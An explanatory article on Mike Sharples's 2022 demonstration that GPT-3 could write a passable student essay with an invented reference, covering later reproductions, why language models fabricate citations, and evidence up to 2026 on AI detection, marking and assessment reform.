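# Mike Sharples's 2022 demonstration of a student essay written by GPT-3

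## The post, its author and the model used

Mike Sharples (2022), emeritus professor of educational technology at the Open University in the United Kingdom, argued in a short article that AI tools able to write students' essays require educators to rethink how they teach and assess. The article appeared on 17 May 2022 on the LSE Impact Blog, a London School of Economics blog about social science and its uses. Sharples presented what he called a graduate student's essay, about 400 words on "learning styles" with headings and a reference, and asked readers what mark it deserved and what its strengths and weaknesses were. He then disclosed that GPT-3, a program made by the American company OpenAI, had written it from an eight-word opening. The only publication in the essay's reference list did not exist.

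The disclosure probably surprised few readers, since the title and introductory lines had already revealed it. The exercise was therefore an illustration, not a blind test of whether teachers can recognise a machine-written essay. It is interesting partly because it predates ChatGPT by six and a half months. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was how most people first learned that a computer could write an essay.

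### Sharples and *Story Machines*

Sharples has a first degree in computational science and a doctorate from the Department of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, according to his Open University staff page, *Prof Mike Sharples*. He spent most of his career designing technology for learners. He was academic lead for FutureLearn, an online course provider, and founding president of the International Association for Mobile Learning. He also started *Innovating Pedagogy*, a series of annual reports on new ways of teaching and assessing.

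Sharples recalls in "Automated Essay Writing: An AIED Opinion", the journal article that grew out of the post, that he got the idea while thinking of ways to promote a book, when he realised that students could use story generators to write essays. He had written the book, *Story Machines: How Computers Have Become Creative Writers*, with Rafael Pérez y Pérez, a professor at the Metropolitan Autonomous University in Mexico City, and Routledge was to publish it in July 2022. He told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that he had first tried GPT-3 on short stories and found them surprisingly coherent. He saw it make up references and studies only when he moved on to student essays and academic papers, and this shocked him. One of the post's classroom suggestions, that students take turns with the program to write stories, reflects the book's subject, and the post ends with a notice for the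 book.

### GPT-3 in May 2022

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user supplies some opening text, called a prompt. The model predicts a continuation, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text until it stops or reaches a limit. Sharples likens this to text completion on a mobile phone, scaled up from the next word or two to a whole story or essay. He calls such programs "Transformers", after the type of neural network they use (the T in GPT stands for the same word). Most people would now call them language models.

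These models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. OpenAI charged for GPT-3 by the thousand tokens.

By the spring of 2022 two kinds of GPT-3 were available, and the difference matters for understanding what Sharples did. The older kind was a text-continuation model, which carried on from the words it received even when they were a request. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern such words would form on a random web page. The newer kind, InstructGPT, was an instruction-following model, and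 it answered the same request by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI employed people to write good answers to users' prompts and to rank several of the model's outputs, then trained GPT-3 further on those examples and rankings. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reported that the company's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The new models still made up facts, but less often. OpenAI made them the default on 27 January 2022, nearly four months before the post.

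Sharples told a reader in the comments that he had used an earlier version of GPT-3 than the default, one trained for text continuation. This explains why his prompt was the first half of a sentence ("The construct of 'learning styles' is problematic because") rather than a request for an essay. In slides for a later talk, *Generative AI and academic writing issues and opportunities*, he told a newer model to act as a student on a Master of Education course and write a high-quality 500-word essay on the same topic, with academic references and evidence from research.

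GPT-3 had only recently become easy to access. OpenAI had offered it since 2020 through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model, but applicants had to join a waiting list. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that tens of thousands of developers were using it by March 2021. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) abolished the list and let developers in "supported countries" sign up immediately. Sharples's statement that "anyone" could open an account is therefore slightly too broad, but a student in a supported country did not need to know how to program. The account came with the Playground, a web page where the user typed a prompt, set a maximum length and pressed "Submit". The forbidden uses listed in OpenAI's announcement included spam, malware and deception, but not coursework.

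ChatGPT, released later, was closely related to the model Sharples used. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year, and offered it as a free "research preview". For ordinary users, it mainly added conversation and free access. OpenAI's staff did not foresee how many people would use it. According to an account that Willison (2023) posted on his blog, the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and a million came within five days.

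### What the post contains

Sharples begins by complaining that discussion of AI in education has focused on personalised tutoring and overlooked Transformers. The essay that follows is sceptical of learning styles, the disputed idea that people learn better when taught in their preferred mode, such as sight, hearing or movement. Its thesis is that a student's style is a product of experience and surroundings, and its evidence is a study by "Dunn and Dunn (1997)" in which students supposedly changed category when the teaching changed.

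After the disclosure, Sharples explains that plagiarism checkers look for text that matches existing sources, so they find no match when GPT-3 generates its sentences instead of copying them. The University of Missouri System later gave its teachers much the same account of Turnitin, the best-known checker, in *Can Turnitin detect AI-produced writing*. It said that even if several students gave the same assignment to the same AI tool, the results would probably vary too much for the software to link them. The body of the post does not discuss AI detectors, which are separate from plagiarism checkers and estimate from features of the writing whether a machine produced it.

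Sharples next reports that he looked up the reference and found that both it and the research it described were false. He notes how little effort and money an essay now takes, and calls such programs "essentially amoral". He grants that GPT-3 could filter bad language, but he also means that these programs do not know what they have written and cannot reflect on it. On this view, made-up studies and indecent remarks both result from that lack of understanding.

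As a first example of how GPT-3 might be used in education, Sharples had it review its own essay by typing "Here is a short assessment of this student essay:" below the text. The resulting review describes the essay as well organised and supported by evidence from research. Its one criticism is that the essay leaves out the implications for teaching, an omission it excuses because the essay is only a brief overview. Sharples thinks the review is reasonable on the surface, but it missed both the false reference and the invented study, and it praised the essay for evidence that did not exist. This leads him to describe students using AI to write assignments and teachers using AI to mark them, in a passage that readers later quoted: "Nobody learns, nobody gains."

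He suggests using the programs in class instead. A teacher could generate a few essays on a topic and have students criticise them and write better ones. Students could write a story with the program, paragraph by paragraph, to get past writer's block. A class could also discuss the ethics and limits of AI, including whether a neural network has a mind.

Sharples ends the post by asking whether assignments that a machine can answer help students learn. He would prefer assessment for learning, which is meant to help students improve rather than only grade them. His examples are constructive feedback, peer assessment and teachback. In teachback, which he does not explain, a student shows understanding by explaining the material to someone else. Sharples was the lead author of the Open University's *Innovating Pedagogy 2016*, which has a chapter on teachback.

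### Five versions in twelve weeks

Sharples published the demonstration five times between May and August 2022. It began as a Twitter thread on 10 May. The post of 17 May gave it the form just described, and on 9 June another of the school's blogs, the LSE Higher Education Blog, reprinted the post with light editing. The reprint keeps the argument but adds subheadings ("AI writes just like you"), shows the essay as a picture, and says that a teacher uses GPT-3 to "offer feedback" rather than to "assess", as in the May post.

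The fourth version has two authors and appeared on 4 July, the day before *Story Machines* was published, on the Campus pages of the magazine Times Higher Education. Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022), in *Original essays written in seconds*, print only an extract from the essay and use the space to forecast how universities would respond. Universities would at first ignore the technology, as they had largely done since 2019. Once students submitted machine-written assignments, universities would set up countermeasures, which would probably fail, and they might then have to resort to costly supervised and oral examinations. Only a few institutions would go further and rethink assessment.

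The journal article followed on 2 August in the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education* and is the fullest of the five. It adds an explanation of why a language model invents sources, some evidence on whether people or software can recognise machine-written text, and a group of more elaborate assignments, which Sharples credits to a respondent on Twitter. In one of these, students generate several AI answers, judge them against the marking criteria and then write an essay that draws on them. Sharples also gave GPT-3 the title of a real paper in the same journal and had it generate an abstract and then a 2,200-word "academic paper", in under five minutes. He doubted that the paper would get past an editor's first look, but expected many more like it.

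Sharples later changed both his description of the essay and his estimate of its cost. In May he presented it as the work of a "graduate student", but in the journal article he called the same text a "brief undergraduate student essay" and rated it mediocre to good. The level was thus his own label, and nobody had measured it. He put the cost at around one US cent for an entire essay in the post, about six cents for 750 words in the July article, and around 50 cents for an essay in the journal article. At the rate he cited in August, six cents per 1,000 tokens for the most powerful GPT-3 model, the 400 words on learning styles would have cost about three cents, while 50 cents would have bought over 6,000 words. All of these sums are tiny compared with the fees of up to £400 that he reported for a 20-page paper from an essay mill, a business that writes students' work to order.

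In September, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022) published a sequel, *Transform learning with AI*, on the London School of Economics' blogs, in which they urged teachers to see the potential of these systems as well as the threat.

### Earlier warnings

Otsuki (2020) had already taken much of Sharples's position in January 2020, before GPT-3 existed. In *OK, computer*, Otsuki expected AI to write C-grade essays within a few years, thought a ban would fail, and proposed bringing the software into the classroom.

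In *How teachers can prepare for AI-based writing*, a May 2020 post on Turnitin's blog, Bailey advised teachers to talk with students about their writing tools, to set specific or personal topics with some of the work done in class, and to adopt software that checks authorship, which Turnitin sells. In the journal article, Sharples quotes Bailey as admitting that a wave was coming in which students "can push a button and the computer writes their paper". In the text now on Turnitin's site, Bailey writes nearly the opposite, that AI will not arrive as a magic button for making papers and that editing tools will instead take over the writing little by little. Turnitin may have revised the article since Sharples read it. If the present wording is the original, the Playground is rather good evidence against Bailey's forecast, because it generates text when the user presses "Submit".

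Since the autumn of 2020, Paul Fyfe, who teaches at North Carolina State University, had required first-year students in an honours seminar of 20 to "cheat" on their final paper. In *The Term Paper Turing Test*, Fyfe describes how students weave text from a language model into their own and try to keep him from noticing, then reveal in an appendix which words came from the machine and reflect on the experience. Sharples cites Fyfe's work in the journal article, though not in the post. Fyfe's experience differed from Sharples's. Few of Fyfe's students concluded that they could or should push a button to get an essay, and he told a later class that used GPT-3, in his instructions, that it generates only sentences and paragraphs of uneven use, not entire papers. But their tasks also differed. Fyfe asked for at least 1,500 words that engaged with three sources from the course, and his students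 used GPT-3 through a writing program that suggested text as they wrote. Sharples asked for an essay on a familiar topic, with no set reading, and accepted what GPT-3 produced.

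## The essay and its fabricated reference

### How Sharples made the essay

GPT-3 produced the essay and its reference in two steps, although Sharples's post gives the impression that it wrote everything from one prompt. He writes in the post that he supplied the opening words and the program "produced the rest, including headings and references". He described the two steps when a reader asked for his settings. He used GPT-3's most powerful version, the Davinci engine, and kept the Playground's standard settings except for a maximum length of 2,000 tokens. The model continued his half-sentence as far as the essay's last words, "they are taught", and stopped. Sharples then typed "References" under the text and submitted it again, and GPT-3 added the entry for Dunn and Dunn. He confirms this account in the journal article and adds that the essay was his first attempt.

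GPT-3 generated a reference list because Sharples typed the heading for one. But it had already cited "Dunn and Dunn (1997)" in the essay's third paragraph and described the research supposedly behind the citation, though nothing in the prompt asked for evidence. Sharples presumably also supplied the title above the first sentence, since GPT-3 only added text after the prompt.

The Spinoff gives the essay's length as 401 words, or roughly 535 tokens. That is about a quarter of the limit Sharples had set, so the limit did not cut the essay short.

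### Attempts to reproduce it

Several readers tried the prompt and got much less. One, Clare, wrote that her first results might just pass for the work of a 14-year-old. After she reset everything and copied Sharples's maximum length, she got a single paragraph of about 100 words, and another reader got only one paragraph too.

Some variation is normal because GPT-3 draws each token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, so two runs of the same prompt soon diverge. Sharples attributed the difference to his older text-continuation model, and suggested that Clare switch to it or ask the newer default model outright for an essay. His explanation is plausible, because a model trained to answer requests may treat half a sentence as a request to finish the sentence, but nobody in the comments reports having tested it. Clare's paragraph, which cited nobody, was closer to the research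 than Sharples's essay because it stated that there is no evidence for learning styles.

Thomas Basbøll, a writing coach who blogs at Copenhagen Business School, provides a better-documented comparison. In *The Automatic C* (2022) and two posts just before it, he described essays he had made with GPT-3 that July, and for one of them he published every setting, prompt and output. He used text-davinci-002, one of the newer instruction-following models. He had the software generate 18 continuations at each step and return only the one the model scored as most probable.

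The essay was about the sleep researcher Matthew Walker. Basbøll typed a title and a key sentence, tidied the result, added another key sentence, and repeated this until he had five paragraphs. When he wrote that scholars had recently criticised Walker's work, GPT-3 cited a 2018 paper in *Science* by "Rosalind Doris" and colleagues and quoted from it. As far as Basbøll could tell, Doris does not exist, but GPT-3 named Doris when he later asked who had written the essay. In later rounds he deleted passages where GPT-3 repeated itself. He ended, as Sharples had, by typing "References", though he needed a few tries to get a usable list. He called the entries "largely fictional, albeit strangely plausible". Of the five, only the one for Walker's book was correct.

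Basbøll reckoned that GPT-3 was getting "mainly Cs, even under my tutelage", but this was his own estimate rather than examiners' marks. Because he steered every paragraph, his experiment does not repeat Sharples's or show how often a single prompt would have produced a whole essay. It does show that a newer GPT-3 model, with different settings, also invented sources on another topic.

Sharples's one essay shows that GPT-3 could produce such a text, which was perhaps enough to warn teachers, but it does not show how often GPT-3 would do so. Sharples used the first attempt, so he did not pick the best of many, but a first attempt could still come out this well even if only one in twenty did. There is stronger evidence that the fabrication was repeatable than that the essay's quality was, because a later commenter on the post asked for citations on several other topics and every one was fake.

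### What is false in the reference

GPT-3 fabricated more than the single entry in the essay's reference list. The third paragraph introduces Dunn and Dunn (1997) as a review of other people's research, but the next sentence describes it as the experiment in which students changed category when the teaching changed. The essay then describes a follow-up study, with no reference of its own, and some findings about age. A careful marker could have noticed the change from review to experiment without looking anything up.

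Most parts of the reference are accurate or plausible. Rita and Kenneth Dunn were among the best-known advocates of learning styles. They might well have used the title "Learning styles: Research and practice", and the authors, year, journal, volume, issue and pages are laid out correctly.

Sharples may have checked the wrong journal. In his journal article, he writes that *Research in Education* exists but had no issue 7(2) in 1997. That journal is British, whereas the reference names the *Journal of Research in Education*, which belongs to the Eastern Educational Research Association in the United States. Its fall 1993 issue is volume 3, number 1, and its spring and summer 2014 issue is volume 24, number 1. Counting from either issue puts volume 7 in 1997, so GPT-3 matched the volume to the right year.

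The issue number is more doubtful. The fall 1993 issue was number 1, which suggests that the journal either came out once a year or ran each volume from fall to spring. The contents pages for fall 1999 and fall 2000 give only a season and a year, which fits one issue a year. If the journal was annual, there was no 7(2). If volumes ran from fall to spring, 7(2) would have appeared in 1998. Sharples was therefore probably right that the issue did not exist, although only the journal's contents for 1997 could settle it. He also looked for a study in which the Dunns claimed that learning styles are flexible, and found none.

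According to the essay, the Dunns found that people have no dominant way of learning, but they built their careers on identifying students' preferences and teaching to them. Rita Dunn held that three-fifths of learning style is biologically imposed. That leaves some room for experience, so the essay's last claim, that preferences develop with age, partly fits the Dunns' views. But the main finding turns two leading advocates of learning styles into critics. A teacher who knew the field would have been suspicious on seeing the Dunns' names, while other teachers would have seen two familiar authors and a tidy reference.

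### How next-word prediction produces a false reference

In the journal article, Sharples explains the error by saying that such programs are models of language, not of experience, and that nobody designed them to check references. This is right, but it does not explain why the fabricated reference looks so convincing. The order in which GPT-3 generated the text helps explain that.

The third paragraph opens with "In a review of this research". In academic prose, authors' names and a year very often come next. Dunn and Dunn were a likely continuation because few names occur as often near "learning styles", and some year in the 1990s was likely too. Once GPT-3 had written "(1997)", the year became part of the text from which it predicted everything after it. A finding had to follow, and the most likely one was critical because the essay had opened by criticising learning styles.

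When Sharples added "References", the essay above it already contained two names and a year. GPT-3 then needed a title made of words common in the field, a journal of education, a volume, an issue and a range of pages. Mathematically, a language model gives a text a probability by multiplying the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

P(text) = P(first token) × P(second token | first) × P(third token | first two) × ...

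The probability that GPT-3 assigns to a reference is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and no factor in this product represents whether the article exists. Training makes real references more probable because they occur in the training text, but the effect is strong only for works that people cite often. An obscure article may have had little effect on the model. GPT-3 also had no catalogue to consult, and once it had written a year, it could not go back and change it if no real article fitted.

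On this account, a model should do best on patterns that recur across many references, such as which volume of a journal goes with which year, and worst on the details of a single article. The examples support this. The Dunn reference has the right volume for 1997. One of Basbøll's false references is to *Psychological Science* 29(1), a real issue from 2018, and names D. Simons, a psychologist who does write about replication.

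Another of Basbøll's essays, on how organisations make sense of events, cites a paper on distributed cognition by Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (2001). The real paper is by Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000). GPT-3 reproduced its title and page numbers exactly but got one author, the order of the names, the year and the volume wrong. The essay also credits Hutchins, Hollan and Norman with a study of naval officers reading radar screens in the Second World War.

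### The same task with later models

Sharples kept using learning styles as his example in talks, informally repeating the demonstration. In the first repeat, *Plagiarism Past, Present, Future* (January 2023), he asked GPT-3 for a high-quality essay with academic references and evidence from research studies, then added the opening words he had used before. The essay had four references. He labelled one paper as fake and one study as invented.

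The most likely target of both labels is Kiger, Lomax and Ross (2018), which the essay cites three times and describes as a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies. The other three references have faults too. *Dynamic Testing* is a real book, but its first author is Sternberg and it came out in 2002, not 2008. The review by Pashler and colleagues is also real, but it dates from 2008, not 2009. The entry for Keefe (1979) is a composite. The essay quotes a genuine definition of learning styles from Keefe, but the title in the reference list belongs to a 1987 report by Claxton and Murrell, and the listed journal published neither. The essay also places the quotation on page 37 of an article that supposedly runs from page 375 to page 409.

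Sharples told this audience that GPT-3 had invented a study "because I asked it to". That cannot be the whole explanation, because his prompt of May 2022 had not asked for any evidence and GPT-3 still invented the Dunns' experiments.

Later that year, Sharples gave a talk to BALEAP, an association of teachers of academic English. His slides, *Generative AI and academic writing*, include two more essays generated from the prompt about a Master of Education student. The first essay has four references, and he again labelled one paper as fake and one study as invented. The fake paper is almost certainly Gurung (2004), cited as a response to the *Journal of College Reading and Learning* published in that same journal. The other three references are real, and their details are correct.

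The second essay lists eight publications, all of which exist. One is the Dunns' 1978 book, which the essay correctly places among the origins of the idea. The list's remaining fault is that it omits Kolb (1984) and Gardner (1983), two real works cited in the text. Sharples labelled nothing in this essay as fake. It is also the only essay in the series that he showed to an audience the following year, in *Generative AI and Education* (Sharples, 2024).

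| Essay | References | Real and correct | Real, with wrong details | Apparently fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| January 2023 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Later 2023, first essay | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Later 2023, second essay | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The direction is clear, but each row has only one essay, and Sharples changed the prompt as well as the model. The topic also favours the models, because almost everyone writing about learning styles cites the same few critical papers, and those are the references a model is most likely to have learned. The same program might have produced a much worse reference list for a student writing about something obscure.

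An essay can cite a real paper and still misdescribe it. A reader has to open the paper to find this kind of error, whereas a search for the title exposes a fabricated reference in a few seconds. The first of the two later essays describes Rohrer and Pashler (2012) as a recent meta-analysis of attempts to teach by learning style. It is actually a two-page commentary, as its page numbers in the reference list suggest. The same essay misreports the 2008 review by Pashler and colleagues as concluding that teaching to learning styles might harm results, when the review found only that there was no adequate evidence of a benefit. Even the essay with eight real references calls that review a meta-analysis, which it is not.

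### Sharples's forecast about accuracy

In the journal article, Sharples thought OpenAI was unlikely to produce tools to check accuracy, because it focused on artificial general intelligence and not on education. He thought other companies might build tools that checked references or added genuine ones, but that these would not fix what he called a "fundamental limitation". He argued that language models have no internal model of the world that anyone can inspect, and so have no basis for reflecting on whether their work is accurate.

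The prediction about OpenAI was doubtful even when Sharples made it. The company had already promoted InstructGPT as making up fewer facts, and in December 2021 it had described WebGPT, an experimental version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited the pages it used. By the time of the BALEAP talk, Sharples was listing a web browser among the features of the paid version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI made web search a standard part of ChatGPT in 2024. Search is not quite the accuracy checker he had in mind, but a model that can look up a reference no longer has to compose one from memory. OpenAI also had an obvious reason outside education to build this, because a general-purpose assistant that makes things up is less useful to everyone.

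His claim about the fundamental limitation has held up better, though not for references themselves. The program that wrote the essay with eight real references still worked by predicting the next token, so prediction does not always produce false references on a well-known topic. But that essay still misdescribed a real paper, which is the sort of error Sharples had in mind when he wrote that adding genuine references would not be enough. It is harder to say whether this error comes from the lack of an inspectable model of the world, because people presumably have such a model and also cite papers they have not read.

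The series ends with an essay from 2023, so it cannot show how often the models of late 2026 fabricate references, with or without web search. Measuring that would require generating many essays on familiar and obscure topics, then checking whether each source exists and whether it supports the sentence citing it.

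## The argument for changing assessment, premise by premise

Sharples never sets out his argument in steps, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A student can get a passable essay in seconds for almost nothing.
2. Checks will not catch it.
3. If AI writes the essays and AI marks them, nobody learns.
4. An assignment that a machine can answer may not help students learn.

Therefore teachers should rethink assessment and move towards assessment for learning.

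The first two premises are factual claims, and the evidence on them is much better now than it was in May 2022. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, though Sharples puts it only as a question.

### Premise 1: a passable essay for almost nothing

Sharples's three prices for an essay ran from one cent to 50. At the rate given in the journal article, the sum for the learning-styles essay, with its 535 or so tokens, is:

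535 × $0.06 ÷ 1,000 = $0.032

The first step cost about three cents. Sharples then submitted the whole text again to get its reference. OpenAI charged for submitted text as well as generated text, so the second step cost about the same and brought the total to around six cents.

One cent would have bought only about 125 words. Fifty cents is far too much for this essay but roughly right for the 20-page essay-mill papers that Sharples mentions in the same paragraph, so he may have had that length in mind. The premise holds at any of these prices, and since November 2022 students have been able to get a short essay from ChatGPT for free.

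The claim about quality needed more support, since nobody had marked the learning-styles essay. Sharples used a small test by EduRef, an education website, as evidence. According to TNW's *Who writes better essays* (2021), EduRef hired professors to set four assignments, gave the assignments to GPT-3 and to a group of undergraduates and recent graduates, and had the professors mark the anonymous results.

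| Subject | GPT-3 | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | C | B, D |
| US history | B− | B, C+ |
| Law | B− | A−, C−, F |
| Creative writing | F | A, B+, D+ |

GPT-3 passed three of the four subjects with ordinary grades, but the study used only one machine-written text per subject. GPT-3 also had help from EduRef, which lightly edited its output for length and repetition. For each of the three academic subjects, the project manager, Sam Larson, generated two papers and kept the more essay-like one, because the other usually just restated the prompt. EduRef called the study exploratory.

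Much stronger evidence came two years after the post. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by AI to unsupervised exams in five modules, covering every year of a British psychology degree. The markers, who did not know about the test, missed 94% of the AI answers and graded them, on average, half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers. In a study of physics marking at Durham University, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave AI-written and student essays similar marks.

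*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a contrary result for a different kind of writing. Admissions officers at one university rated 50 human and 50 AI essays from applicants with similar profiles, and the study concluded that applicants who submit AI-written essays are penalized. An admissions essay is supposed to sound like one particular person, which is perhaps where a model's prose is weakest.

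Students also think that the subject matters. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute. About 42% agreed that AI content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 25% of arts and humanities students did. Even so, the premise is now true of much coursework. The evidence for it was weaker in May 2022, when it consisted of one unmarked essay and EduRef's four.

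### Premise 2: checks will not catch it

Sharples was right about plagiarism checkers. He reports in the journal article that two of them each rated the essay over 95% original. Two checkers gave the essay in his January 2023 talk scores of 100% and 91%.

Sharples's evidence about AI detectors was thin. He asked GPT-3 whether a human or a computer had written the learning-styles essay, and it answered that a computer was more likely. It gave a similar answer about the introduction to one of his own highly cited papers, citing a "somewhat stilted, awkward style of writing". In January 2023 it attributed a new essay it had written to a human, because no computer could write so well. These answers show only that GPT-3, which wasn't built to detect AI writing, was bad at it.

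He argued more generally that any program powerful enough to detect machine-written text could often be defeated by an equally powerful generator, in a "futile computational arms race". This is too hasty, because a student has to know what a detector flags in order to evade it, and a university can keep its detector private. But many detectors are open to anyone, and Sharples and Pérez y Pérez add that light editing by the student makes detection even harder.

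The arms race has turned out to matter less than the risk of wrongly accusing students. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English as AI-generated. Detectors have changed since then, but they still disagree with one another. For *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), researchers ran 36 pieces of student writing through two popular detectors, whose scores for the same text differed by 26 percentage points on average and by almost 80 at most. The researchers stopped using the detectors and relied on an expert, who identified one submission as largely AI-generated, which the student admitted.

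Even a low error rate produces many false accusations at a large university. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes a memo from Washington State University, where a detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. At an assumed error rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag almost 1,500 honest assignments. A firmer figure in the memo is that a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the detector's score was the only evidence. The university cancelled its contract in February 2026. Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reports that other US universities are also turning away from detectors. In the UK, 42% of the undergraduates whom Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed said that the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI,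 down from 53% a year earlier. Some who had never used AI for an assignment still worried about being flagged.

"Futile" is still too strong, because a detector can be useful for comparing groups. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let some students use AI for an essay and forbade it to others. The share of text that their detector flagged was 22 percentage points higher in the group allowed to use AI, and the difference disappeared a week later when nobody could use it. A department could use such figures to learn how much AI-written work it receives, but disciplining one student on a single score is much harder to justify.

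Human readers do better than Sharples allowed. He cited a 2021 study that found people detect machine-written text "at chance level", but most of the admissions officers could tell the two kinds of essay apart, though imperfectly. Unlike the markers in the study by Scarfe and colleagues, however, the officers knew to look for machine-written essays.

One reader of the post, who had found that every citation ChatGPT gave was fake, thought the problem could be solved by asking for references and checking them. Sharples partly agreed. He had told The Spinoff that countermeasures would probably fail "apart from obvious ones such as checking citations and references". A fake reference is in one respect better evidence than a detector's score, because a student can be asked to produce the article. But real references are no evidence that the student wrote the essay. A student can replace the fake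 ones in a few minutes, and by late 2023 Sharples was showing an AI-written essay with eight real references.

### Premise 3: "Nobody learns, nobody gains"

The claim that nobody gains is literally false, since the student gets a mark and the teacher saves an evening of marking. Sharples fears that students and teachers will keep exchanging essays and marks when no one is learning. His evidence is GPT-3's review of the essay, which praised it for research that did not exist.

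In this exchange, a machine writing the essay does more harm than a machine marking it. A student who submits a machine's essay has skipped the work, whoever marks it, while a student who wrote the essay has still done the work and loses only the feedback and a fair grade if a machine marks it badly. The premise therefore depends mainly on who does the writing, and students' own reports of this are less bleak than the slogan. In the 2026 survey, 94% said they had used AI to help with assessed work, but the most common use was to have concepts explained (61%), and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment, up from 3% in 2024. Students may under-report this last use.

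There is now much better evidence on machine marking than GPT-3's one review. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They tried 27 versions of the marking instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human marks and 1 is perfect agreement, the best results were 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

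Human markers also disagree, and at Cambridge the best model's ranking of the essays agreed with the human marks about as well as human markers agree with one another. But every model marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, so averaging the models did not remove the error. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the models also rewarded length, range of vocabulary and complexity of sentences more than human markers did. This fits Sharples's remark that GPT-3 reviewed the surface of the essay and missed its meaning.

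In the Durham study, AI markers gave AI-written essays lower marks than students' essays, contrary to what GPT-3's flattering assessment of its own work might suggest.

Feedback from a teacher seems to matter. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients with or without an AI tool, and with or without feedback. Students who had both AI support and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who had AI support alone scored lowest and were the most confident.

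### Premise 4: assignments that a machine can answer

Sharples asks whether teachers are "really helping students learn" when they set work that AI can answer. The implied inference, that students don't learn from such work, is weak. A child may still learn something by doing long division on paper, even though a pocket calculator can do it.

On a more charitable reading, Sharples may mean that if a program can answer a question without understanding, a student can too, since he stresses that GPT-3 does not understand what it writes. That is probably true of some essay questions. But GPT-3 managed without understanding because it had trained on an enormous amount of text, and a student who has not done so must read a few things and think about them. The argument is also too broad now, because models can answer almost any written question and we would have to reject nearly all of them.

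The experiment by Contractor and Reyes is a fairly direct test. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. ChatGPT could have written any of these essays. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the difference was 3.9 points. So students still learned something from an assignment that a machine can do, and on average they learned more when the machine was available.

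How students used AI seems to have made a difference. Those who had it do the work for them handed in essays that graders rated above those of the group without AI. A week later, writing unaided, they had lost that advantage. This is weak evidence about cause, because students chose how to use AI and only 9% of the AI users, perhaps as few as seven people, used it this way. But it illustrates a better version of the fourth premise, which is that when a machine can do an assignment and the marker cannot tell, the finished work no longer proves that the student has learned.

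Grades outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, who studied grades at a research university in Texas from 2018 to 2025, told Axios, "We have a C student who is now an A student" (*The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, 2026). In England, staff and students from at least 127 institutions contributed to *Making AI work for students* (2026), which the regulator, the Office for Students, produced with the charity Advance HE. The report found that many unsupervised assessments "can be completed to a high standard using AI tools" with little engagement from the student (quoted in Goldbach, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, 2026). This finding is based mostly on the views of staff and students rather than a test, but it agrees with the marking studies.

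The revised premise is better supported than the original, but it leads to a different conclusion. If finished work proves nothing, the obvious response is to watch students do the work in supervised exams. Sharples wanted assessment for learning, which does little to certify what students know, and universities have to both support learning and certify knowledge.

### The remedies

Students could use AI to complete several of the tasks Sharples proposes, which is the problem he was trying to solve. He suggests that students criticise AI-written essays and write better ones, but GPT-3 had already criticised its own essay in the same post, and a student can generate the better version too. The exercise works in a classroom, where the teacher can see whether students are doing the work themselves. It was also easier in 2022, when students could spot an invented study in an essay like GPT-3's.

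Co-writing has some indirect support. In the essay-writing experiment, students who both learned from AI and had it do some of the work outscored the group without AI in both sessions. But the students wrote short analytical essays, and Sharples had stories in mind.

Peer assessment assumes that students wrote the work their peers assess, and a student can also ask a model to write the peer review. Teachback is more robust if it is done face to face, because the listener can ask questions the student has not prepared for. Sharples offers no evidence for either method in the post, though both were familiar long before GPT-3.

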